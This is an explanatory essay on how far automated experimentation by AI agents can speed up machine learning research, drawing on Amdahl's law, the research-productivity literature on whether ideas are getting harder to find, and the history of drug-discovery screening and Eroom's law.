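# How far automated experimentation can speed up machine learning research

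## The experimental loop in machine learning research and what can be automated

Machine learning research runs on an experimental loop: choosing an idea, coding it, running it, analysing the result and deciding what to try next. Automated experimentation is the use of software to do some or all of this work. Researchers have automated parts of the loop for years, mostly the search for good settings. In 2025 and 2026 they began to automate much more of it with agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps and can edit a codebase, start training runs and write up the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, now use agents every day in the research that leads to their next models. People disagree about how much faster machine learning advances as a result, partly because they use "faster" to mean different things.

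### One experiment, from idea to adoption

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. The optimiser is the rule that sets the size and direction of each adjustment. Most developers have long used an optimiser called AdamW. Other researchers have proposed replacements that, in their own tests, train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals in the kind of trial a developer would want before switching.

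Somebody first has to decide to work on optimisers rather than, say, the training data, and then choose which of the many proposals to test. These decisions take experienced people's time and almost no computing power, but they determine how later time and computing power are used. They require research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) counts taste as an area where people still have the advantage over the company's Claude models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly describes people setting the priorities, with high-level planning a minimal part of what agents produce. Agents do propose experiments, and in one project that Anthropic published in April 2026 they designed all of them, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

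The next step is writing the code. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon and Soap work with whole matrices of parameters. This requires more arithmetic at every training step, and keeping the overhead below 10% takes a good implementation. Until recently, this step mainly took up staff time. Agents have probably taken over more of it than of any other step. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, by the company's own count, and engineers can give it a goal without saying how to reach it. OpenAI's researchers also use agents to diagnose failed jobs on the company's infrastructure, a kind of problem they used to take to another team's office hours.

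Researchers normally test a new optimiser on small models before trying it on a full-size one. Wen and colleagues began with models of 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters. These runs are proxy experiments, small tests that researchers use to predict what will work at full scale. The computing power they use is called experiment compute, which covers trial runs but not the final training of a released model or the running of agents. Each optimiser has its own settings, such as the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model). A fair comparison needs the best settings for each optimiser, and finding them takes more than one run. The team changed one setting at a time, kept the value that worked best, and cycled through the settings until nothing improved.

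This step takes computing power and time. Wen and colleagues had 128 of Google's TPU chips, roughly equal to 12 of Nvidia's H100s, which is very little by large companies' standards. An agent can start a batch of runs at midnight, watch them and restart the ones that crash. Monitoring is among the uses of agents that grew most noticeably at OpenAI during 2026. But an agent can't make a run finish sooner on the same chips unless it makes the training code more efficient. Each round of tuning also starts from the result of the previous one, so the rounds couldn't all run at once even with unlimited chips.

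Interpreting the results is difficult. An optimiser can look excellent because the AdamW baseline it is compared with has poor settings. Wen and colleagues took a widely copied recipe for a model of 100 million parameters and made AdamW up to twice as fast by correcting only the learning rate. That gain is as large as most of those claimed for rival optimisers. Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because even similar optimisers can need very different ones. Comparing optimisers halfway through training can also mislead, since their curves may cross before the end. An agent can plot all this in minutes, using almost no staff time or compute. But somebody still has to suspect that the baseline is poorly tuned, and deciding which results to trust is part of what Anthropic means by "taste".

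An optimiser that wins at small scale then has to win at a larger one, in this case 1.2 billion parameters. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, and developers usually increase both together. Going from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters therefore takes about 85 times as much compute per run, and nearly 700 times as much with the longest training that Wen and colleagues tried, which used eight times the usual amount of text per parameter. They extrapolated the settings for that size from the smaller runs instead of repeating the search. The best rivals' advantage over AdamW, 1.3 to 1.4 times at the smallest size, shrank to about 1.1 times. Another benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), tested models from 124 million to 720 million parameters and ranked an optimiser called Mars above Muon, whereas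 Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to batch size, the amount of text that a model processes before each adjustment. Two careful teams can therefore reach different conclusions from small-scale runs, and an agent that runs either procedure faster will reach the same conclusion sooner, whether or not it is correct.

The last step is to adopt the change or drop it. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text, accounted for over 95% of the training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, so a developer that switches optimisers risks nearly its whole training budget on evidence from much smaller models. Few developers had switched when Wen and colleagues wrote; the notable exception was Kimi K2, another large Chinese model, whose developers used a variant of Muon. The decision takes little time, and at OpenAI people still make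 it. Whether or not the developer adopts the change, the result informs the next idea. For instance, Soap and another optimiser, Kron, overtook Muon when models were trained on much more text per parameter, which justifies a further experiment.

A research organisation also does many other tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. Estimating the effect on a whole project from such ratings also requires knowing how much of the project's time each task takes.

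### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up a program only in the parts that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose the project takes time T, that a share p of this time goes on steps which agents make s times as fast, and that the rest stays as it was. The new duration is

(1 − p)T + pT/s

and dividing the old duration by the new one gives

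speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which no improvement in the accelerated steps can exceed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to agents, treating them as the processors and the new part of a task, which needs human thought, as the part that doesn't get faster.

In a hypothetical ten-week project, coding, launching runs and routine analysis take seven weeks, and waiting for results and deciding what they mean take three. If agents do the seven weeks of work ten times faster, it takes 0.7 weeks and the project takes 3.7, making it 2.7 times faster overall. If they do that work instantly, the project still takes three weeks, which is 3.3 times faster than the original. This further improvement in the agents saves 0.7 weeks, less than the team would save by cutting one week of waiting.

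| Share of project time that agents accelerate | Project speed-up if that share becomes 10 times faster | Project speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The slow steps also come to take up most of the time. In the ten-week project, their share rises from 30% to 81% after the tenfold speed-up. Anthropic has run into a similar problem, as its engineers now push so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort.

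The formula can easily give too high a figure, because agents create work as well as removing it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out that estimating research speed from agents' abilities requires counting the time people spend writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. If supervision adds one week to the 3.7 weeks, the project is 2.1 times faster instead of 2.7.

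The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it holds the content of the project fixed. In Cunningham's (2025) terms, Amdahl's law treats accelerated and unaccelerated work as perfect complements, with an elasticity of substitution of zero, so no amount of one can replace any of the other. Research may be less rigid. A team that can run experiments quickly can try twenty learning rates where it would once have thought hard about three. Cunningham calculates that making a tenth of the work five times faster raises output by 8.7% under Amdahl's assumption and by 12.0% with an elasticity of one half. John Gustafson made a related objection about computers in 1988, that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones early. Similarly, a team with agents might test thirty optimisers in the time it used to need for ten. *The Novelty Bottleneck*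 accepts this objection only for routine work, since the new parts still have to wait for a person.

### Faster tasks, more effort, faster progress

The speed-up of a task is the time it takes without an agent divided by the time it takes with one. It is the easiest of the quantities to measure but also the easiest to overrate, because people who have agents take on different tasks. METR (2026), analysing its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, warned against treating the time saved on assisted tasks as a productivity multiplier. Someone may do those tasks ten times as fast without creating ten times as much value. For example, a researcher who used to test four variants of an optimiser by hand may now have agents test forty. Testing forty by hand would have taken her ten times as long as testing four, but she had not thought the other thirty-six worth her time, so the value of her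 work has presumably not risen tenfold.

According to a METR note on task substitution (2026), under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value is at least the speed-up on the old mix of tasks and at most the speed-up on the new mix. The speed-up on the old mix leaves out the benefit of rearranging one's work. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call cases where the speed-up on the new tasks far exceeds the gain in value "Cadillac tasks". Kwa (2026) gives an example from METR's office of redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Measuring output by the amount of code can be even more misleading. A person who codes four times as fast and spends twice as long coding writes eight times as much code, but some of it may do the same thing in more lines.

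Research effort is the combined input to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide it into human labour, AI labour and experiment compute. A company can increase effort without making any task quicker, by hiring people or buying chips. Making a task quicker adds only to the labour. Kwa therefore distinguishes the gain in a researcher's output from the speed-up of research and development as a whole: if everyone at a company gets twice as much done but the chips stay the same, total effort less than doubles. The shortfall depends on how tightly compute limits the work.

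The output of research is progress, and a common measure of it is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and this year's need 50, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. An optimiser that really is 1.1 times as fast adds 10%, ignoring the extra arithmetic at each step. A company can also get a better model by spending more on the final training run, but that doesn't change algorithmic efficiency. Progress speeds up when efficiency grows at a higher rate than before, for example by doubling every six months instead of every year. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research effort. If effort doubles while productivity halves, the rate of progress stays the same.

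There is a serious possibility that machine learning research is becoming less productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort. The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. If the same is happening in machine learning, agents that run more experiments will speed up research only if the increase outweighs the decline in what each experiment yields. A laboratory that ran ten times as many experiments, each with a tenth of the benefit, would progress no faster than before.

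## How research productivity has changed across scientific and industrial fields

Economists have argued for decades about whether research gets harder as a field advances, because theories of economic growth depend on the answer. In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which a constant number of researchers keeps an economy growing at a constant rate. In this model, research productivity stays the same however much people have already discovered. Romer conceded that discovery might become harder but saw no evidence of it in recent history, according to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026).

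The best-known test of this assumption is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They concluded that effort had risen steeply and research productivity had fallen in almost every case they examined. Their 2017 working paper of the same title gives estimates for each field.

### Measuring effort and output

Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity by dividing a field's progress by its research effort. They generally measure progress as the growth rate of the field's output, such as transistors on a chip or bushels per acre. They usually measure effort as spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the average earnings of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This spending includes equipment and materials, so buying a machine instead of hiring ten people still counts as effort. The measure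 also gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as they earn less. Dividing by consumer prices instead would make research seem less productive just because researchers' pay had risen along with everyone else's.

### Chips, crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law and equivalent to continuous growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that the combined relevant R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since density kept growing at about the same rate, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The estimate depends on which spending is counted. Weighting each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors gives only an eightfold fall. Counting only Intel's R&D gives a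 347-fold fall, presumably because the company was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's R&D.

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort to improve corn seed rose by a factor of 23 between 1969 and 2009. Research productivity fell further, by a factor of 52, because yield growth also slowed. If effort includes research on pesticides and other crop protection, it rose only about fivefold and productivity fell by a factor of 12. Cotton is an exception, as its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year on this broader measure.

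In medicine, the team compared years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific publications, which they used as a measure of effort because they couldn't find research spending by disease. Each clinical trial on cancer published in 1985 was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people; by 2006 the figure was just over one. Approvals of new drugs per unit of effort also fell. Publication counts are weaker evidence than the chip series, since researchers may publish more papers for the same amount of work. Cancer research productivity also rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, so a field can apparently get easier for a while, which matters for a field as young as language modeling.

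To check whether these cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues examined publicly traded American companies. They measured output by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, and effort by R&D spending. Research productivity fell by around 10% a year on average, though a small minority of firms improved. Sales can change for many reasons besides research, and firms often go public after a burst of growth that they couldn't have kept up anyway.

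For the whole American economy, research output is measured as growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Productivity has fallen by more than effort has risen because growth has also slowed. At this rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

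### The Jones law of motion

Charles Jones, one of the team, had proposed an alternative to Romer's model in 1995. Its central equation, the Jones law of motion, is usually written with two exponents:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as transistor density or algorithmic efficiency. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If β is zero, constant effort gives constant growth, as in Romer's model. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth the same effort produces.

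The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort raises growth at a given moment. Doubling effort doubles growth if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

Now suppose that A grows at a steady rate g_A and effort grows at a steady rate g_E. For the left side of the equation to stay constant, the right side must too. A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g_A, while E^λ grows at the rate λ·g_E, so the two have to cancel out:

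β · g_A = λ · g_E

λ/β = g_A / g_E

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, the percentage gain in A that each 1% of additional effort has brought over the long run. On a steady path, one can calculate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

For chips, transistor density has grown about 35% a year (g_A) and research effort about 7% (g_E), so r is about 5. If the industry had permanently doubled its effort and then let it grow at the old rate, transistor density would eventually have been 2^5, or 32, times as high as otherwise. Those five extra doublings would have put the industry about ten years ahead. The growth rate of density would have jumped at first and then drifted back to 35%.

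### When progress feeds its own research

In that example, the extra effort comes from outside: somebody decides to spend more. The outcome is different if progress itself supplies the effort. An AI company would be in this position if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency let it do twice as much research with the same chips. Effort is then proportional to A, so E = cA for some constant c, and the law of motion becomes

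growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is larger than 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If r equals 1, growth stays constant. If r is below 1, A keeps rising but ever more slowly.

Under the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With the chip estimates, λ = 1 and β = 0.2, this factor is 0.57. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take about 14 months and the third about eight. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would happen in less than five years, so the equation would have to break down before then. Real chips never accelerated like this because the effort behind them grew by 7% a year instead of 35%.

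The value of r shows whether progress would accelerate, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, r is again 5, but each doubling takes 76% as long as the last instead of 57%. Feedback may also be weaker than proportional. If doubling A multiplies effort by only 2^s, with s below 1, progress accelerates when s·r exceeds 1. For example, if doubling algorithmic efficiency raised effort by 41%, s would be 0.5 and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

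### Falling productivity with r above 1

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so research productivity as they define it equals θ · A^(−β), which falls as A grows whenever β is above zero. Setting λ to 1 also makes r equal to 1/β, which is greater than 1 when β is between 0 and 1. A field with a β in that range would therefore accelerate if its progress fed back fully into effort, even though its research productivity is falling.

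Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but chips also improved much faster. Transistor density doubled more than twenty times, while the economy's total factor productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimate β, the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% rise in the level of technology, A. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by about 35%, which gives a β of 0.2, the smallest positive value they found. The faster fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that chip researchers were running out of ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues think it happened because demand for computers drew ever more effort into chip research.

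The table gives the working paper's estimates for other fields, with r calculated as 1/β. The crop figures include research on crop protection.

| Field and output | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, transistors per processor | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed firms, market value | Three decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
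| Listed firms, employment | Three decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Whole US economy, total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat, yield | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans, yield | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Corn, yield | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Cotton, yield | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | Not meaningful |

Medicine has no entry because life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade, not by a constant percentage. Among the fields with falling productivity, only chips are clearly above the threshold. Listed firms are close to it, and the economy and the other three crops are far below. Since productivity fell in fields on both sides of the threshold, the finding that ideas are getting harder to find can't by itself show whether AI research would accelerate. That depends on the r of AI research, which other researchers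 have estimated.

The chip estimate of 5 is also uncertain. If effort grew at 4.8% a year, as in the eightfold estimate, r would be about 7; on Intel's figures alone, it would be about 2.6. Help from outside the industry could inflate the estimate, since Bloom and colleagues point out that advances in fields such as materials science may improve chips. This doesn't weaken their finding that chip research has become less productive, because outside help makes it look more productive. But if that help grew over the decades, it contributed to the 35% growth, and r for the industry's own R&D is lower than 5.

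The value of r also depends on the units of A. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness grows at half the rate of the count and r is 2.5. This makes it risky to compare chips, which Bloom and colleagues measure in transistors, with the economy, which they measure in total factor productivity. Acceleration depends on how much research effort a given gain in A makes possible.

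### Disputes over the historical series

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues first question the definition of an idea in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. For chips, Bloom and colleagues effectively count an idea as something that raises transistor density by a fixed percentage. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than falling 18-fold. The critics also object that the definition changes between fields. Life expectancy and crop yields have both risen in roughly straight lines, yet Bloom and colleagues measure gains in life expectancy in years and gains in crop yields in percentages.

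Bloom and colleagues admit in their paper that the definition is a convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. They justify the exception for medicine by pointing to the long, steady rise in life expectancy. This answers the objection about chips but not the one about crops.

For chips, the two results are consistent. With λ = 1, percentage growth per researcher scales as A^(−β), while the number of transistors added per researcher scales as A^(1−β). Since β is about 0.2, the first falls as A grows and the second rises. The second rises only if β is below 1, which is also the condition for r to be above 1, so the critics' measure is more useful for judging whether a field could accelerate. Chips meet that condition easily, but corn does not, because yields only about doubled while percentage growth per researcher fell 12-fold, which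 means the bushels added per researcher fell too.

Guzey and colleagues also try to show how fragile the 18-fold figure is. They start from the eightfold estimate, which leaves out R&D unrelated to semiconductors, and suppose that half of the remaining research concerned other products, such as solar cells. That reduces the increase in effort to fourfold. If the best people had also left for software, and the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas as before, effective effort wouldn't have risen at all. If ageing companies had also become half as good at getting ideas into production, effective effort would have halved.

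The first of these steps comes from Bloom and colleagues. The others are assumptions, and Guzey and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. But the direction of the corrections is what matters for acceleration. If effort grew less for the same 35% growth in density, r is larger, so anyone who accepts these corrections should believe that chip research had even better returns than Bloom and colleagues estimated.

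Critics have a stronger case against total factor productivity. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields grew by 16%. It is hard to believe that technology got worse in those years. Recessions and regulation affect the statistic, and it largely omits free products such as Wikipedia. Bloom and colleagues accept that it also reflects how well the economy allocates its resources, and they use the narrower cases partly because economy-wide figures can mislead. But the narrower cases can miss new fields that may open up as progress in old ones slows, which matters less when the question concerns a single field such as machine learning.

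Another explanation for falling productivity is that research has drawn in less able people. According to Fort and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu showed in 2024 that average research productivity declines as more workers choose research over production, but only temporarily. The decline would presumably stop once the share of workers in research stopped rising. Dividing R&D spending by wages corrects for this if pay follows research ability. But the average graduate may also have become less able as more people went to college, which would make this correction incomplete. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues therefore assume that the wage of an equally able graduate rose one percentage point a year faster than their data show. This reduces the yearly fall in the whole economy's research productivity from 5.3% to 4.1%, and β from 3.4 to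 2.5, which still leaves r at only 0.4. The β for chips stays at about 0.2.

Fort and colleagues dispute the link between ideas and growth. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so if regulation or weak competition slows growth, they will conclude that ideas have become scarce. To measure ideas separately from growth, Fort and colleagues used census records of all American private employers from 1977 to 2021 and counted patents as ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose from 1977 to 2017. Among publicly listed companies, which earlier research had relied on, patents per dollar fell, but heavily cited and breakthrough patents per dollar increased.

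A given firm's patents also became more responsive to its R&D. Doubling R&D went with about 20% more patents at the start of the period (an elasticity of 0.26) and 39% more at the end (0.48). Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship didn't weaken over time. The growth that firms shared regardless of their patents declined after 2002, which is why the paper's title describes growth, not ideas, as harder to find.

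Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, many useful ideas are never patented. Those unpatented ideas may have become scarcer. The paper's estimates are also correlations within firms, not experimental results. Still, they give good reason to doubt that the β of 3.4 for the whole economy measures the difficulty of research. They are less relevant to chips, where Bloom and colleagues counted transistors directly instead of inferring progress from sales or economic growth.

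Fort and colleagues also object that the Jones law can fit any series if one chooses a new β for each field and period. Bloom and colleagues accept that β differs between products and use this to explain why some technologies improve faster than others. If β does differ, one cannot assume that its value for chips or corn holds for machine learning.

### Human researchers behind every series

Human researchers did the work in all of these fields, and their numbers and budgets grew gradually. Research effort on chips, for example, rose by about 7% a year for four decades. Agents could multiply a laboratory's labour within months, and there is little historical evidence of what such a jump would do. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 partly because they expected gradual growth to cause little duplication, but they accepted that doubling research within a single year might cause a good deal. Fort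 and colleagues' patent elasticities are all well below 1, which also suggests that a firm that doubles its R&D gets much less than twice as many ideas, at least within a few years.

The series also combine people and equipment into one total. When a chip company hired engineers, it generally bought them laboratories too. But agents would increase labour without adding chips for experiments, and a single R&D figure can't show what happens when one input grows so much faster than the other.

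Some of the measured decline may come from limits that apply only to people. Bloom and colleagues cite a 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting older before their first patent and working in larger teams. He concluded that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. A company can train a language model on the existing literature once and then run many equally able copies, none of which needs years of study. If long training and less able recruits account for much of the decline, a β estimated from human research is too pessimistic for agents. But copies of one model may also propose much the same experiments, which would make λ lower for agents than for people.

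## What automated experimentation did for drug and materials discovery

Drug companies have already experienced a jump in experimentation similar to the one agents may bring to machine learning. From the 1980s they automated much of their early research, until each chemist could make hundreds of times as many molecules as before, but new drugs still became more expensive to develop.

### Eroom's law

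A drug project often starts with a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target, test the promising ones in cells and animals, and try a few of those in people. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) lists how much the tools for the early steps had improved, and *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats the list. Combinatorial chemistry, which makes many molecules at once by joining chemical building blocks in different combinations, raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. High-throughput screening, in which robots test a whole library of molecules against a target, cut the cost of such tests tenfold from the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find new targets, became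 over a billion times faster after the 1970s.

The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. Scannell and his colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 while spending kept growing. Drugs that reached clinical trials were also more likely to fail than in the 1970s, which is surprising if better tools were picking better molecules.

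Counting approvals is a crude measure of output, because an mRNA vaccine that let billions of people return to normal life counts the same as a drug that barely improves on an old one. The FDA's standards have also changed since the 1960s. But a hundredfold fall is too large to be explained by the measure alone, and several financial measures of the industry's research have declined too.

The 2012 paper gave four main causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with every good drug that already exists, as if each new song had to beat the whole Beatles catalogue and the old records were nearly free. Generic drugs, the cheap copies that appear when patents expire, have grown from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now. The second cause is that regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules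 later. The third is that companies tended to spend too freely on research in the hope of beating their rivals to market. The fourth is that they overestimated how much molecular biology and brute-force screening would raise the odds that a molecule works in patients.

The list leaves out the most familiar explanation, that researchers had already picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this seldom specify what the fruit is, and that their argument is circular because they judge how hard it is to reach by how much research costs. Chemists could make a practically infinite number of molecules, but they may have run out of good ways to test them.

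### The recovery since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010, and annual approvals have since roughly doubled. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports 46 novel drugs in 2025 and an average of about 47 a year over the decade ending in 2025. Half of the 2025 drugs were for rare diseases, which each affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The typical new drug therefore helps fewer people than before. Scannell considers the recovery modest compared with the earlier fall.

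Companies are also trying many more candidates to get these approvals. The data company Citeline counted 5,995 drugs in development in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. The count includes approved drugs being tested for new uses. It fell slightly at the start of 2026, partly because Citeline changed how it collects data.

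Drug development costs haven't come back down, at least for the largest companies. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a consultancy's review of its own figures, puts the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, and attributes the increase mainly to more complex trials and harder diseases. The expected return on research spending fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Returns depend on sales forecasts as well as on research, and much of this recovery comes from GLP-1 drugs, the very lucrative new treatments for obesity and diabetes. Without them, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

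### Scannell and Bosley's decision model

Scannell and Bosley asked why such large gains in throughput had achieved so little. They built a mathematical model in which each candidate drug has a score on a test, such as an experiment on mice, and a result on the outcome that matters, such as whether it would win approval. The test's validity is the correlation between the two across all candidates. A validity of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and a validity of 0 means it is useless.

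The company accepts every candidate that scores above some threshold. To accept only the top hundredth, it has to test about a hundred candidates for each one it accepts, and for the top thousandth, about a thousand. Higher throughput helps by letting the company set a higher threshold. The model then gives the share of accepted candidates that are truly good as a function of throughput and validity.

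Across much of the range they examined, raising validity by 0.1, for example from 0.4 to 0.5, improved the company's choices more than testing ten times as many candidates. In some cases the same change could offset a hundredfold difference in throughput. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small, if they could detect it at all. When validity is very low, even increasing throughput by several orders of magnitude makes little difference.

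Using several weak tests is usually worse than using one good one. In one example, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes its top-scoring tenth. A single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a validity of 0.6, find one for every 70, and a larger share of the candidates they pass are bad. A second test can make the selection worse if its results agree closely with the first test's but poorly with the real outcome. Repeating the same test doesn't raise its validity either, because repetition averages out random error but doesn't correct a test that consistently measures the wrong thing.

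Scannell and Bosley suggest why validity may have fallen over time. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so researchers used them to find good drugs. When those drugs became cheap generics, little money was left in the field, and companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the available models are poor. Researchers therefore tend to stop using good models once good drugs have been found, but can keep using poor ones for decades because the disease remains uncured.

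The model shows that a modest drop in validity could have cancelled the gains in throughput, but this remains a hypothesis because nobody has measured the validity of enough tests over enough years to show that it did. History gives the hypothesis some support. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors found many important drugs by trying small numbers of candidates directly on patients. This method is slow but highly valid, and would now often be unethical.

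The recovery also fits this explanation, because genetic methods let researchers identify patients whose disease has the same simple cause and build laboratory models of that cause, mostly for rare diseases and some cancers. Pammolli et al. (2020) similarly point to the benefits of biomarkers (measurable signs such as a mutation) in cancer research. Regulation may also have contributed, since 33 of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2025 went through at least one FDA programme for speeding up development or review.

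### The best of many trials

A simpler calculation shows why validity matters so much. Suppose a researcher tests N variants of something and keeps the one with the highest score. Let Y be a variant's test score and R its true value, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If both follow a normal distribution and their correlation, the validity, is ρ, then

R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) · ε

where ε is the part of the true value that the test can't detect. It has an average of zero and is independent of Y. Since the researcher chooses by Y alone, ε still averages zero for the winner, which leaves

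expected true value of the winner = ρ · m(N)

where m(N) is the expected highest score among N variants. The table gives m(N) and the true gain for tests of three different validities, all in standard deviations.

| Trials, N | Expected best score, m(N) | True gain at validity 0.3 | True gain at validity 0.5 | True gain at validity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
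| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.47 |

The first ten trials yield a best score 1.5 standard deviations above average. The next ninety raise the best score by only 1.0, the next nine hundred by 0.7 and the next nine thousand by 0.6. Increasing the validity of the trials raises the whole gain proportionally.

With a validity of 0.5, going from 100 trials to 10,000 raises the true gain from 1.25 to 1.93. A researcher could get the same gain with 100 trials by raising the test's validity to about 0.77 (1.93 / 2.51). Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 has the same effect as raising validity from 0.5 to 0.59, which is close to Scannell and Bosley's rule of thumb, although they measured something slightly different. A test with a validity of 0.5 would need well over 100,000 trials to match 100 trials at a validity of 0.9.

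If a laboratory switches to a cruder test so that it can run 100 times as many trials, and validity drops from 0.5 to 0.33, it gains nothing. It may not notice, because the winning score still rises from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations even though the winner's true value stays the same.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. One is that the quality of variants follows a normal distribution, in which extremely good variants are very rare. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* summarises a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum in which the returns to random search depend on how the quality of ideas is distributed. If there is a limit to how good an idea can be, progress eventually stops. If ideas follow a Pareto distribution, which has many more extreme values, each tenfold increase in trials multiplies the best result by the same factor. A field where a few ideas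 are worth thousands of times more than the rest would therefore gain much more from running many trials than the table suggests.

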